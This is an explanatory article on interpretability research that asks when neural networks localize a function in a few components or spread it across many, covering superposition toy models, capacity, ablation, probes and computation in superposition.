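# What determines whether a neural network localizes a learned function or distributes it across components

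## What does it mean for a computation to be localized or distributed?

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, its weights, rather than from instructions that a programmer wrote. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, and nobody decides where in the network any particular job will happen. Recognizing French text, for example, may depend on a few parts of the network, or on thousands that also do other work. A function is *localized* if a few parts perform it and do little else, and *distributed* if many parts perform it, most of which also serve other functions. Anyone who hopes to inspect, edit or remove a function needs to know which it is. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who bring methods from neuroscience to the study of AI, raise this question about deception, asking whether a model's representation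 of the truth, or of an intention to deceive, is in particular parts of the system or spread throughout it.

A network could detect French text with a single neuron that outputs 1 on French and 0 on anything else, and every later step that depends on the language could use that neuron's output. It could also use fifty neurons that each supply one fiftieth of the same signal. Setting the single neuron to zero would leave the network unable to distinguish French from English, while setting one of the fifty to zero would only reduce the signal from 1 to 0.98, which would probably change nothing.

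Real models show something like both localized and distributed computation. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, found neurons that fire almost only on French text in Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. Setting one such neuron to zero raised the loss (the prediction error that training reduces) on French text by 8% in the model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in the one with 6.9 billion. The effect may be smaller in the larger model because other neurons contribute to the same function or because the model relies on that function less, and this measurement can't distinguish between the two.

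### The parts of a network

A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum: $h_j = \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$. The function $\sigma$ is often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and a layer's outputs form a list of numbers called its activation vector, with one axis for each neuron.

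Most language models are transformers. They cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and alternate two kinds of layer. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which move information between token positions. An MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") holds the neurons and works on each position separately. Every layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, so that after layer $i$

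$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $a$ is the attention output and $m$ the MLP output. Later layers take their input from this sum. Two neurons many layers apart can therefore push the same quantity up or down.

Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly moving every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss $L$: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. The prediction loss depends only on the network's outputs, so it is the same whether one neuron or fifty produce them. Whether training uses one neuron or fifty must therefore depend on a shortage of neurons, the statistics of the data, a penalty on the weights, or the path training takes.

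A *component* is any part of a network that an experimenter can switch off individually, such as a weight, neuron, attention head or layer. A *feature* is a property of the input, or a quantity computed from it, that the network represents, for example whether the text is in French.

### Compactness, selectivity and redundancy

The word "localized" combines three properties that don't always occur together. Compactness is how few components a function needs. Selectivity is whether those components serve only that function. Redundancy is whether other components could take over if some of them failed.

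A good case for seeing the difference comes from Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They searched Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, for small groups of neurons that matter together across ten million prompts. One group has six neurons in six different layers, and it promotes words that begin with a vowel after the article *an*. To test whether the group $C$ was necessary, they switched it off and measured how far the next-token probabilities $p$ moved, as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree:

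$$\mathrm{Nec} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, p^{-C}\big).$$

The median was 4.99, a very large change. To test whether the six neurons were sufficient, they kept those six and four others that matter on a large share of all prompts, and switched off the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers. The median fell to 0.053. The six neurons are therefore nearly enough, provided that the attention heads and the other 26 layers work as usual.

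So the function is compact, but it is also redundant within the group. Whichever single neuron Shilov and colleagues removed, the mean divergence stayed between 0.06 and 0.07, even though the strongest of the six can perform most of the function alone. A different small group, which copies a name from earlier in the text, is not redundant in this way, since removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Selectivity is harder to establish. The *an* group passed both tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in *an*, but a neuron could contribute a little to many other predictions without ever passing both tests.

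Compact functions can be unselective. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer whose summed activity picks out the phrase "social security" almost perfectly, though each neuron also fires on many unrelated phrases. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called *polysemantic*.

Compactness can vary even when the algorithm does not. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained small networks to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 31. With two versions of the training rule they got the same method of calculation, which treats the numbers as angles on a circle, at similar accuracy (99.8% and 97.6%). They then counted the neurons in use through the size $a_j$ of each neuron's outgoing weights:

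$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j a_j\big)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}.$$

This equals the full number of neurons if all the $a_j$ are equal, and 1 if only one of them is nonzero. Of 256 neurons, one rule used about 154 and the other about 254. The more distributed networks survived random deletion of neurons better, while the more compact ones could lose more neurons to pruning, which removes the least useful components. The exact counts are somewhat unreliable, because a neuron with large outgoing weights may seldom be active. When Sager and colleagues weighted each neuron by its activity, the share in use fell from 60% to 34% for the first rule and from 99% to 81% for the second, but the second still used more.

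### The choice of unit

The fifty-neuron detector of French is distributed across neurons, but if all fifty are in one layer, the function is localized to that layer. Their joint signal also lies along a single direction in activation space, the one that weights all fifty neurons equally.

How much the unit matters in practice is clear from Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are". They ranked the units by estimated influence, kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average values. With $m$ for the model's preference for the correct verb form, they scored a set $C$ by its faithfulness,

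$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ means that every unit sits at its average. If they took as units the neurons inside the MLP layers, the sets were about 100 times smaller than if they took the coordinates of the same layers' outputs. Only a matrix multiplication lies between the two. With a better ranking method, about 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect score.

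A claim that a feature is localized needs to name the kind of component it is localized in. If any direction counts as a component, the claim is empty, because every feature that has a direction occupies exactly one component by definition. Components can also be too coarse, since everything is localized in the network as a whole. Sensible choices lie between these extremes and depend on the architecture. For mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many parallel subnetworks, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* for using the whole expert.

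### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Two neurons and two features are enough to show why a messy-looking neuron need not mean a messy representation. Let the features $f_1$ and $f_2$ take the values 0 or 1. In the tidy arrangement the neurons simply equal the features: $h_1 = f_1$ and $h_2 = f_2$. Now rotate both feature directions by 45°, an example that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use in their survey. The neurons become

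$$h_1 = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Both neurons now respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. The rotation loses no information, because the feature directions, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(-1,1)/\sqrt2$, are still at right angles. For example, $(h_1+h_2)/\sqrt2$ recovers $f_1$ exactly.

Superposition is one explanation for polysemanticity, which is a property observed in neurons. A network is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, which forces some of the features' directions to overlap. If three features lie in the same plane at 120° to each other, a readout along one direction also picks up minus one half of each of the other two. This error is called *interference*. Shi and colleagues require both that the directions overlap and that some decoder can still recover every feature to a stated accuracy. Without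 the second condition, overlapping representations that had lost information about the features would also qualify.

Why would a network ever prefer the tidy arrangement? If the next step is purely linear, there is no reason, since the following weights can absorb the rotation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, make this point about word embeddings, whose axes mean nothing in particular. A nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately changes the picture. Here is what a ReLU does to the rotated arrangement:

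| $f_1, f_2$ | Neurons before ReLU | Neurons after ReLU | $f_1, f_2$ as read out afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71, 0.71 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | 0, 0.71 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 | 0, 1.41 | 1, 1 |

The third row is now wrong, and no other linear readout gets $f_1$ right in all four rows. In the tidy arrangement, the ReLU doesn't change any row. The nonlinearity therefore makes the neuron axes special, or *privileged*, and Arora and colleagues suggest the same explanation for their hundredfold difference.

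A privileged axis encourages a network to give each neuron one job but does not guarantee it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes small networks trained on tasks such as taking absolute values, with enough neurons for a perfect solution in which each neuron has one job. Even when the networks were wide enough to reach zero loss reliably, they tended to learn polysemantic solutions. Its author thinks superposition probably causes much of the polysemanticity in real models, but has not shown that polysemanticity occurs there without superposition.

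### Measuring where a function is

*Ablation* means switching off a component and measuring what changes. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the score of a component $A$ in a model $M$ as

$$\Delta(M, A) = P(M^{\setminus A}) - P(M),$$

where $P$ is the average loss on some task and $M^{\setminus A}$ is the model without the component. "Without" can mean several things. An experimenter may set the component to zero, to its average, to its value on a random other input, or to whichever constant does the least damage, the option that Li and Janson favour. The choice matters because the score mixes the loss of useful information with harm from a replacement value that misleads later layers. Redundancy pushes the score the other way: each of the six *an* neurons, ablated alone, would look useless.

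A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a feature $y$ from a model's activations. A $k$-sparse probe may use only $k$ neurons. In the version that Herbst and colleagues use, the experimenter scores each neuron by

$$a_j = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=1] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=0]\,\big|,$$

keeps the $k$ neurons with the highest scores, and fits a logistic regression to those alone. If the probe does well at $k=1$, one neuron tracks the feature. If it does well only at $k=50$, the feature seems to be smeared across many.

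Probes show only where a feature seems to be represented, for reasons that Gurnee and colleagues give. A probe finds correlation, and the model may not use the neuron. A feature like "is an athlete" may need several neurons without any superposition, because each sport has its own neuron. Selecting neurons for a probe also leaves out redundant ones. A probe can also miss rare features that a neuron responds to. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with a score above 0.95 (where 1 is perfect), yet more than half of its activity came from section headings. A poor score doesn't prove that a feature is absent, either. Shi and colleagues work through a case with two features stored in one dimension as $h = f_1 - f_2$. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while the best linear readout never explains more than half of the variance of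 either.

*Graph modularity* ignores activations and looks at the wiring. It treats neurons as nodes and weights as links, divides the nodes into groups, and compares the links inside groups with what chance would give. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applies the standard formula to neural networks:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{ij}\Big(A_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\Big)\,\delta(c_i, c_j).$$

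Here $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between neurons $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the total strength of neuron $i$'s links, $m$ is the total strength of all links in the network, and $\delta$ is 1 when the two neurons share a group and 0 otherwise. The subtracted term is the expected strength of the link if links were random.

A network can have a high $Q$ and still show little functional specialization. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, joined two subnetworks of 100 neurons and showed each a different handwritten digit. The task required the subnetworks to exchange only one bit, whether the digit was odd or even, so each could have specialized in its own digit. With two equal groups, $Q$ cannot exceed 0.5. At $Q = 0.35$, where about 18% of the possible links between the subnetworks existed, the study found little or no specialization. On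 two of its three measures, specialization began to rise only when $Q$ exceeded 0.49.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a tool for finding units, not scoring them. It is a second network trained on the activations $x$ of the first. It computes a much longer list of numbers, $f = g(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$, nearly all of them zero on any given input, and then rebuilds $x$ as a sum of learned directions, one for each nonzero entry. Researchers hope that each direction matches one feature, including features that the neurons hold in superposition. But the autoencoder is trained to rebuild $x$ accurately from few directions, and a direction can help with this without playing any part in the first network's computation. The autoencoder may also split one feature into several. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting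 points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

### Importance, frequency and activation sparsity

Explanations of where features end up in a network use three quantities that are easy to confuse. *Importance* is how much the training loss rises, per occurrence, when the network handles a feature badly. *Frequency* is how often a feature or task occurs in the training data. *Activation sparsity* is the share of inputs on which a feature is absent. For a single feature, frequency is one minus sparsity. When there are many features, their overall sparsity determines how often two are active at once and interfere, while frequency shows which features or tasks are more common.

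In a toy model the experimenter sets these by hand. Elhage and colleagues generate artificial inputs in which feature $i$ is zero with probability $S_i$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. They train a small network to reproduce the inputs under the loss

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

where $x'_i$ is the network's reconstruction and $I_i$ is the importance. A feature with importance 10 that is active on 1% of inputs then costs a network that outputs zero for it exactly as much, on average, as a feature with importance 0.1 that is always active. The two differ in how well they can share space. The rare feature seldom meets another rare one on the same input, while the constant one gets in the way every time.

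Researchers can't adjust these properties directly in natural text. French is rare in a mostly English collection of documents, but within a French document it is present at every token and affects almost every prediction. Agreement after *an* is frequent and has a clear right or wrong answer. Shilov and colleagues suspect that a function gets its own small group of neurons when it is both commonly used and needs precision. They did not test this, and they note that their method also finds frequent behaviours most easily.

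## Which features get a dimension of their own in toy models?

Several things could determine whether a network stores a feature in one place or in many. A shortage of dimensions is the easiest to study because an experimenter can create it on purpose. The experimenter chooses a list of features, trains a network with too few dimensions to hold them all separately, and looks at how it represents each one. Elhage and colleagues built the model that most later work starts from, and a few lines of algebra explain much of its behaviour.

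### The model and its three outcomes

The inputs are the artificial ones described earlier, each a list $x$ of $n$ features. The network squeezes the features into $m<n$ hidden dimensions and then tries to rebuild them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that stores feature $i$. The same matrix, transposed, reads the features back out, and $b$ is a list of adjustable constants, the biases. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by the importances $I_i$. Before the ReLU, the output for feature $i$ is

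$$\|W_i\|^2x_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(W_i\cdot W_j)\,x_j+b_i,$$

or signal plus interference plus bias.

Training leaves each feature in one of three states. The network may drop the feature, so that $W_i$ is close to zero and the bias supplies the feature's average value. It may give the feature a dimension of its own, with $W_i$ about one unit long and at right angles to every other feature's direction. Or it may represent the feature in shared dimensions, where its direction overlaps with those of other features.

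A feature can have its own dimension in $h$ without lining up with a single neuron, because no nonlinearity acts on $h$ and so its axes are not privileged. The model can show when features share dimensions, but not whether a feature with its own dimension would also line up with a single neuron.

Without the final ReLU, sharing never pays. Elhage and colleagues write the loss of the linear version roughly as

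$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\big(1-\|W_i\|^2\big)^2+\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_i\cdot W_j)^2 .$$

The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features, and the right-hand sum rises as their directions overlap. Without a ReLU, the best compromise is always to keep the $m$ most important features and drop the rest. The ReLU changes this by setting negative outputs to zero, which makes negative interference harmless when only one feature is active. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features in a plane, at 120° to each other. The network recovers any one of them exactly if it is active alone. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the hidden layer is the same as for an empty input, so no decoder could tell the two inputs apart. Sharing dimensions therefore adds little error only if features are seldom active together.

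Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five features of different importance in two dimensions. When all the features are always active, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. When each feature is absent on 80% of inputs, the network stores the top four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions along one line, and drops the fifth. When each is absent on 90% of inputs, it stores all five as the corners of a pentagon.

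### Two features and one dimension

In that experiment, importance and activation sparsity both affect every feature at once. To separate them, Elhage and colleagues reduced the problem to two features and one hidden dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied the share of inputs on which each feature is active from 100% down to 1%. At every setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They plotted the results as a map with three regions, which they call a phase diagram. In one region the network doesn't represent the second feature, in another it gives that feature the whole dimension, and where both features are active rarely enough, it stores them in opposite directions along the dimension.

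The boundaries can be found by hand. Leave out the biases, let each feature be active independently with probability $p$, and let the importances be 1 and $r$, with $r$ no greater than 1. If the network keeps only the more important feature, $W=[1,0]$, it pays for the other one whenever that is active. The average square of a uniform value is 1/3, so the cost is

$$L_{\text{dedicated}}=\frac{rp}{3}.$$

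In an opposed pair, $W=[1,-1]$, the hidden value is $x_1-x_2$ and the two outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$. Both are exact unless both features are active. In that case the larger feature comes out too small by the value of the smaller one, and the smaller comes out as zero, so both errors equal the smaller value. Its average square is $\int_0^1 t^2\cdot 2(1-t)\,dt = 1/6$, which gives

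$$L_{\text{shared}}=\frac{p^2(1+r)}{6}.$$

Sharing therefore wins when

$$p<\frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

For equally important features ($r=1$), the threshold is 1, so an opposed pair beats dropping a feature at any $p$ below 1. For $r=0.1$, the threshold is 0.18, so each feature must be absent on more than 82% of inputs for an opposed pair to beat dropping one.

| Importance $r$ of the second feature | Probability $p$ | Cost of dropping it | Cost of sharing |
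|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.017 | 0.046 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.0018 |

Activation sparsity matters so much because the loss from dropping a feature grows with $p$, while the loss from sharing a dimension grows with $p^2$. Importance matters only as a ratio between the two features. Sharing adds $p^2/6$ to the more important feature's loss regardless of its partner's importance, so that feature gets the dimension to itself when its partner is too unimportant to offset the added loss.

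The exact boundary depends on details of the set-up. If features are either 0 or 1, as in the version that Shi and colleagues work through, equally important features should share a dimension only when $p<1/2$. Biases also move the boundary. With a bias, a network that drops a feature can output the feature's average, $p/2$, which reduces the loss from $rp/3$ to $r(p/3-p^2/4)$. If the opposed pair still has no biases, the threshold falls to $4r/(2+5r)$, or 0.57 for $r=1$ and 0.16 for $r=0.1$.

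In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case without biases exactly. He found a fourth arrangement, which he calls a "confused feature" regime. When both features are important and often active, the best weights are both close to $1/\sqrt2$, with the same sign, and the network outputs the same blend for each feature. For $r=1$ and weights of exactly $1/\sqrt2$, the loss is $p/3-p^2/4$, which is lower than that of the opposed pair once $p$ exceeds 4/7. Equal features that are active most of the time therefore neither get their own dimensions nor form an opposed pair. McGrath also found settings where the loss has two separate minima, so a network can end up in the worse one.

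### Many features, unequal frequencies

With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that as activation sparsity rises, the number of dimensions per stored feature stays at 1 and then for a long stretch at 1/2, rather than falling smoothly. At 1/2, the features form opposed pairs. Individual features also cluster at other fractions, such as 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons. However, a network can treat equally important features differently. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes a phase of full representation from a partial one, in which directions already overlap but the network still leaves out some features.

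The effect of a feature's frequency is less clear. Elhage and colleagues started with five equally important features arranged in a pentagon, each active on 5% of inputs, and changed the frequency of one. As it became more frequent, the other directions moved away from it. When it became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network dropped it and stored the remaining four as two pairs of opposite directions. This fits the idea that a rare feature contributes little to the loss. But Jain (2024), in *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, gave five equally important features a range of frequencies and found that the network dropped the most frequent ones.

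Readers of Jain's post offered two explanations. A frequent feature needs more of a dimension to itself, so dropping it may make room for several rare ones. Alternatively, the bias may be responsible. With a bias, dropping a feature that is present with probability $p$ adds $p/3-p^2/4$ to the loss. This peaks at $p=2/3$, and dropping a feature present on every input adds no more than dropping one present on a third of them. Jain's experiment used only eight random seeds for each case and can't show which explanation is right. His other cases agree better with the two-feature formula. When the most important features were also the most frequent, they tended to get their own dimensions. When the most important were the rarest, every feature that the network stored shared its dimension with others.

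### Capacity

The fractions 1/2 and 2/3 come from a general measure. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define a feature's capacity through the dot products between directions, $G_{ij}=W_i\cdot W_j$:

$$C_i=\frac{G_{ii}^2}{\sum_j G_{ij}^2}.$$

It is 1 for a direction at right angles to all the others, 1/2 for each member of an opposed pair, and 0 for a dropped feature. Capacities behave like a budget because they can't add up to more than the width $m$. To see why, treat the dot products as a matrix, $G=W^\top W$, with columns $g_i$. These columns span a space of at most $m$ dimensions. Let $P$ be the projection onto that space and $e_i$ the $i$-th unit vector. Then $G_{ii}=e_i\cdot g_i=(Pe_i)\cdot g_i\le\|Pe_i\|\,\|g_i\|$, and so

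$$C_i=\frac{G_{ii}^2}{\|g_i\|^2}\le\|Pe_i\|^2=P_{ii},\qquad \sum_i C_i\le \operatorname{tr}P\le m .$$

When a network divides its capacity budget optimally, a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature with a fractional share. Otherwise, moving capacity from one of these features to another would reduce the loss. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity would still reduce the loss by more than this amount at $C_i=1$, and no capacity if it would reduce the loss by less even at $C_i=0$. Fractional shares are therefore optimal only when capacity has diminishing returns.

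Scherlis and colleagues work this out for a network that has to output $y=\sum_i v_i x_i^2$ using too few neurons that square their inputs. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and $v_i$ sets how much each one contributes. The statistic that matters is the kurtosis $k=\mathbb{E}[x_i^4]$, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher for a variable that is usually near zero and occasionally large. With the lengths of the directions chosen optimally, the value of a little more capacity is

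$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i}=2\left(\frac{(k-1)\,v_i}{(k-3)\,C_i+2}\right)^{2}.$$

If $k>3$, the denominator grows with $C_i$, so returns diminish. If $k<3$, the last part of a dimension is worth more than the first, so it is best to give the most valuable features a full dimension each, one at a time, and drop the others.

Activation sparsity raises kurtosis. A feature that is active with probability $p$, and uniformly distributed around zero when active, has kurtosis $k=9/(5p)$, which exceeds 3 when $p$ is below 0.6. Features share dimensions if their $v_i$ is between $2\lambda/(k-1)$ and $\lambda$, where $\lambda$ depends on the available width. At $p=0.5$, the largest $v_i$ in this range is 1.3 times the smallest. At $p=0.1$, it is 8.5 times the smallest, and the loss from dropping a feature can differ by a factor of about 72 between features that share. The rarer the features are,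 the larger the difference in importance needed for one of them to get its own dimension.

The number 3 is specific to this loss function and to independent features centred on zero, so it doesn't carry over directly to other models. In the network of Elhage and colleagues, features share dimensions more readily. Scherlis and colleagues found that, with six features in three dimensions, this network can keep a feature in superposition even when that feature is orders of magnitude more important than any other. This doesn't happen in the quadratic model.

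Two networks that divide capacity equally can still differ in how localized their features are. In the model of Elhage and colleagues, the feature directions often fall into small groups at right angles to each other. A pair of opposite directions takes up exactly one dimension, so after a suitable rotation a single neuron carries only those two features. In the quadratic model, all the shared features form one large group, and each spreads over many neurons whatever the rotation. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) finds that trained toy models use nearly all of their capacity, and proves that using all of it forces the features into groups at right angles to each other. The theorem doesn't fix the size of the groups, which is what matters for inspecting single neurons.

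### Correlated features

All of this assumes that features occur independently. When Elhage and colleagues made the occurrence of some features depend on others, features that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions, where they can't interfere. Features that always occurred together ended up at right angles if there was room, and side by side if there wasn't. With still less room, the network merged them and stored only their sum.

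Features share dimensions more easily when they are never active together, but in one small experiment it didn't help if they were active together and only never mattered at the same time. *Conditional Importance in Toy Models of Superposition*, a post about the experiment, uses 20 features in 10 dimensions, where only one half of the features counts toward the loss on any given input. The networks stored about 16 to 18 features, much as they did with fixed importances, and paired features within a half as readily as across halves. When the features of the irrelevant half were set to zero instead, the network stored all 20 and never let features of the same half interfere. The results differ because an active feature causes interference even when its value doesn't count toward the loss, while a feature that is absent from the input does not.

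Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, used the same form of network with correlations from real text. Each input records which of 10,000 common words, the features, occur in a passage from Wikipedia. They found that interference can be useful when features are correlated. "Christmas" is more likely to occur in a passage that contains "December", so if the two directions overlap positively, "December" correctly raises the output for "Christmas". The network reconstructed "Beatles" and the band members' surnames fairly well on real passages, explaining more than half of their variance, but hardly at all when one of these words was the only active input. Much of the evidence for such a word is therefore stored with other words, which the feature's own capacity does not measure.

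This works best when dimensions are very scarce. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on 12 features correlated in a ring, like the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a ring. With six to ten it used opposed pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature its own dimension. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights during training, also favours the arrangements that use correlation. In the network trained on words, the months separated at a smaller width than the first ten Roman numerals. There may be no single width at which a real network stops sharing dimensions, since each group of features has its own.

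### Mixing when there is room

In the Alignment Forum post on polysemanticity, the small networks trained to take absolute values mixed features even though they had enough neurons, so a shortage of neurons can't explain the mixing. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) proposes another cause, incidental polysemanticity, in which random starting weights happen to assign two features to the same neuron and training then strengthens the overlap.

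Their mechanism needs some pressure toward using few neurons, for example a penalty on the absolute size of activations. Each feature begins with small random weights to every neuron. Learning to rebuild the feature makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all of them at the same rate. Large weights grow and small ones vanish, until a single neuron carries the feature, usually the one that had the largest weight at the start. Two given features begin with the same favourite neuron with probability $1/m$. There are about $n^2/2$ pairs of features, and in half of the collisions the two weights have opposite signs, so that a ReLU readout can still tell the features apart and nothing pushes them off the neuron. The expected number of such collisions is

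$$\frac{n^2}{2}\cdot\frac1m\cdot\frac12=\frac{n^2}{4m}.$$

For 256 features, this is 64 with 256 neurons and 4 with 4,096, and experiments over that range matched the formula. But the training inputs contained only one feature at a time, so an opposed pair caused no error. If both features were sometimes active together, the pair would cause some error, which training could reduce by separating them. The effect is probably weaker in data where features often occur together.

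The two causes predict different things when one widens the layer. Sharing that comes from a shortage should end roughly when $m$ reaches $n$. Chance collisions only become rarer in proportion to $1/m$, and with 256 features it would take about 16,000 neurons to bring the expected number down to one. Repeating the training with new random weights is another test. Chance pairs should change from run to run, whereas a shortage tends to pair features that rarely occur together, and would do so every time. (With independent, equally important features the pairs would vary under either cause, so the test needs correlated data.)

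The starting point alone can also affect whether neurons mix features. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger trained networks that began with negative biases and had no penalty on activations. The neurons separated features about as cleanly as the best that a penalty produced, and the loss was lower. If a different start removes the mixing without raising the loss, a shortage of dimensions didn't force it. Unfinished training can also give a misleading result. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a network with 20 features and 20 dimensions at first seemed to hold 82% of its features in superposition when each was absent on 99% of inputs, because training had stopped too early.

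These tests are much harder to run on a language model because nobody knows $n$. Shi and colleagues point out that recovering more than $m$ features from a layer of width $m$ would establish that the layer holds more features than dimensions. Finding neurons that respond to several things is not enough to show this. Even a layer that holds more features than dimensions could contain some neurons that mix features by accident.

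### What the toy models leave out

In the toy models, the experimenter chooses the features, represents each with a single number, and fixes its importance. In a trained network, the features are unknown, some may need several dimensions, and a feature's importance depends on what later layers do with it. The training rule also matters. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that weight decay alone can tune how much a toy model's features share dimensions.

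The toy models also have only one narrow layer, which every input passes through, so a function can't spread over several layers. Dimensions are so scarce that there is little room for spare copies, so the models provide almost no evidence about redundancy. Most of them only store and return features, whereas a real network has to compute new ones. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. The tradeoff between the loss from dropping a feature and the loss from interference probably does, but there is much less reason to trust any particular threshold.

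## Does computing a function follow the same rule as storing a feature?

A real network stores features and also computes new ones, such as whether a text is both French and about law. A layer needs only a direction in its activation space to store a feature, but it usually needs a nonlinear step to compute a new one. In an MLP layer, only the neurons provide that step.

Take two features that are each 0 or 1. A single neuron can compute whether both are present:

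$$x_1 \wedge x_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1).$$

If the same neuron also takes $x_3$ as input, its output is the same when $x_1$ and $x_3$ are active as when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are active. This interference occurs before the ReLU, and no later step can remove it using this neuron's output alone. A network *computes in superposition* if, despite such interference, it computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons.

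Elhage and colleagues give a small example, a network trained to output the absolute value of each input feature. Separate circuits would need two neurons per feature, since $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. When the features were rare, the network instead shared neurons between features. According to Shi and colleagues, when one neuron wrongly raised an unrelated output, another pushed that output below zero, and a final ReLU set the negative value to zero.

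### Computing every AND at once

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) designed a layer that computes the AND of every pair of $n$ features. With one neuron per pair, this would take $n(n-1)/2$ neurons. In their construction, each of the $m$ neurons reads a random subset of the features, which includes any given feature with probability $q$. The neuron's input weights are 1 and its bias is −1, so it fires only if at least two of the features it reads are active. To recover the AND of one pair, the readout averages the outputs of all the neurons that read both features.

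Suppose there are 1,000 features, three of them active on any input, and 10,000 neurons with $q=0.1$. About $mq^2=100$ neurons read both features in a given pair. If both features are active, each of these neurons outputs 1, or 2 in the tenth of cases where it also reads the third active feature, so their average output is 1.1. The average is 0.2 if only one feature in the pair is active and 0.03 if neither is, so a threshold of 0.5 separates the cases for a typical pair. The layer computes 499,500 ANDs, about 50 for every neuron. Each neuron contributes to about 4,950 ANDs, but removing one would barely change any of them because each AND depends on about 100 neurons.

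For a fixed number of active features, Hänni and colleagues prove that a width proportional to $\log^8 n/\varepsilon^2$ keeps every error below $\varepsilon$. This width grows very slowly with the number of features $n$, but Shi and colleagues calculate that $\log_2^8 n$ is already about 25 billion for a million features. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and constant factors ignored, the formula gives more neurons than there are pairs of features. If the features arrive in superposition, the required width grows roughly as $\sqrt n$. Stacking such layers also requires extra layers to clean up the accumulated error.

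The AND of two features can be readable even in a network that never learned to compute it. Hänni and colleagues prove that a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair of features from a wide enough layer with random weights. The readout adds the activations of neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign and subtracts the activations of those whose weights have opposite signs. A probe may therefore detect an AND spread over a whole layer even though the model never uses it.

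### The gap between representing and computing

About $\log N$ dimensions are enough for a layer to represent which few of $N$ features are active, because they have room for $N$ nearly perpendicular directions. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that computing $N$ features takes at least about $\sqrt{N\log N}$ neurons. Ignoring constant factors, about 20 dimensions are enough to represent a million features, but computing them takes at least about 4,500 neurons.

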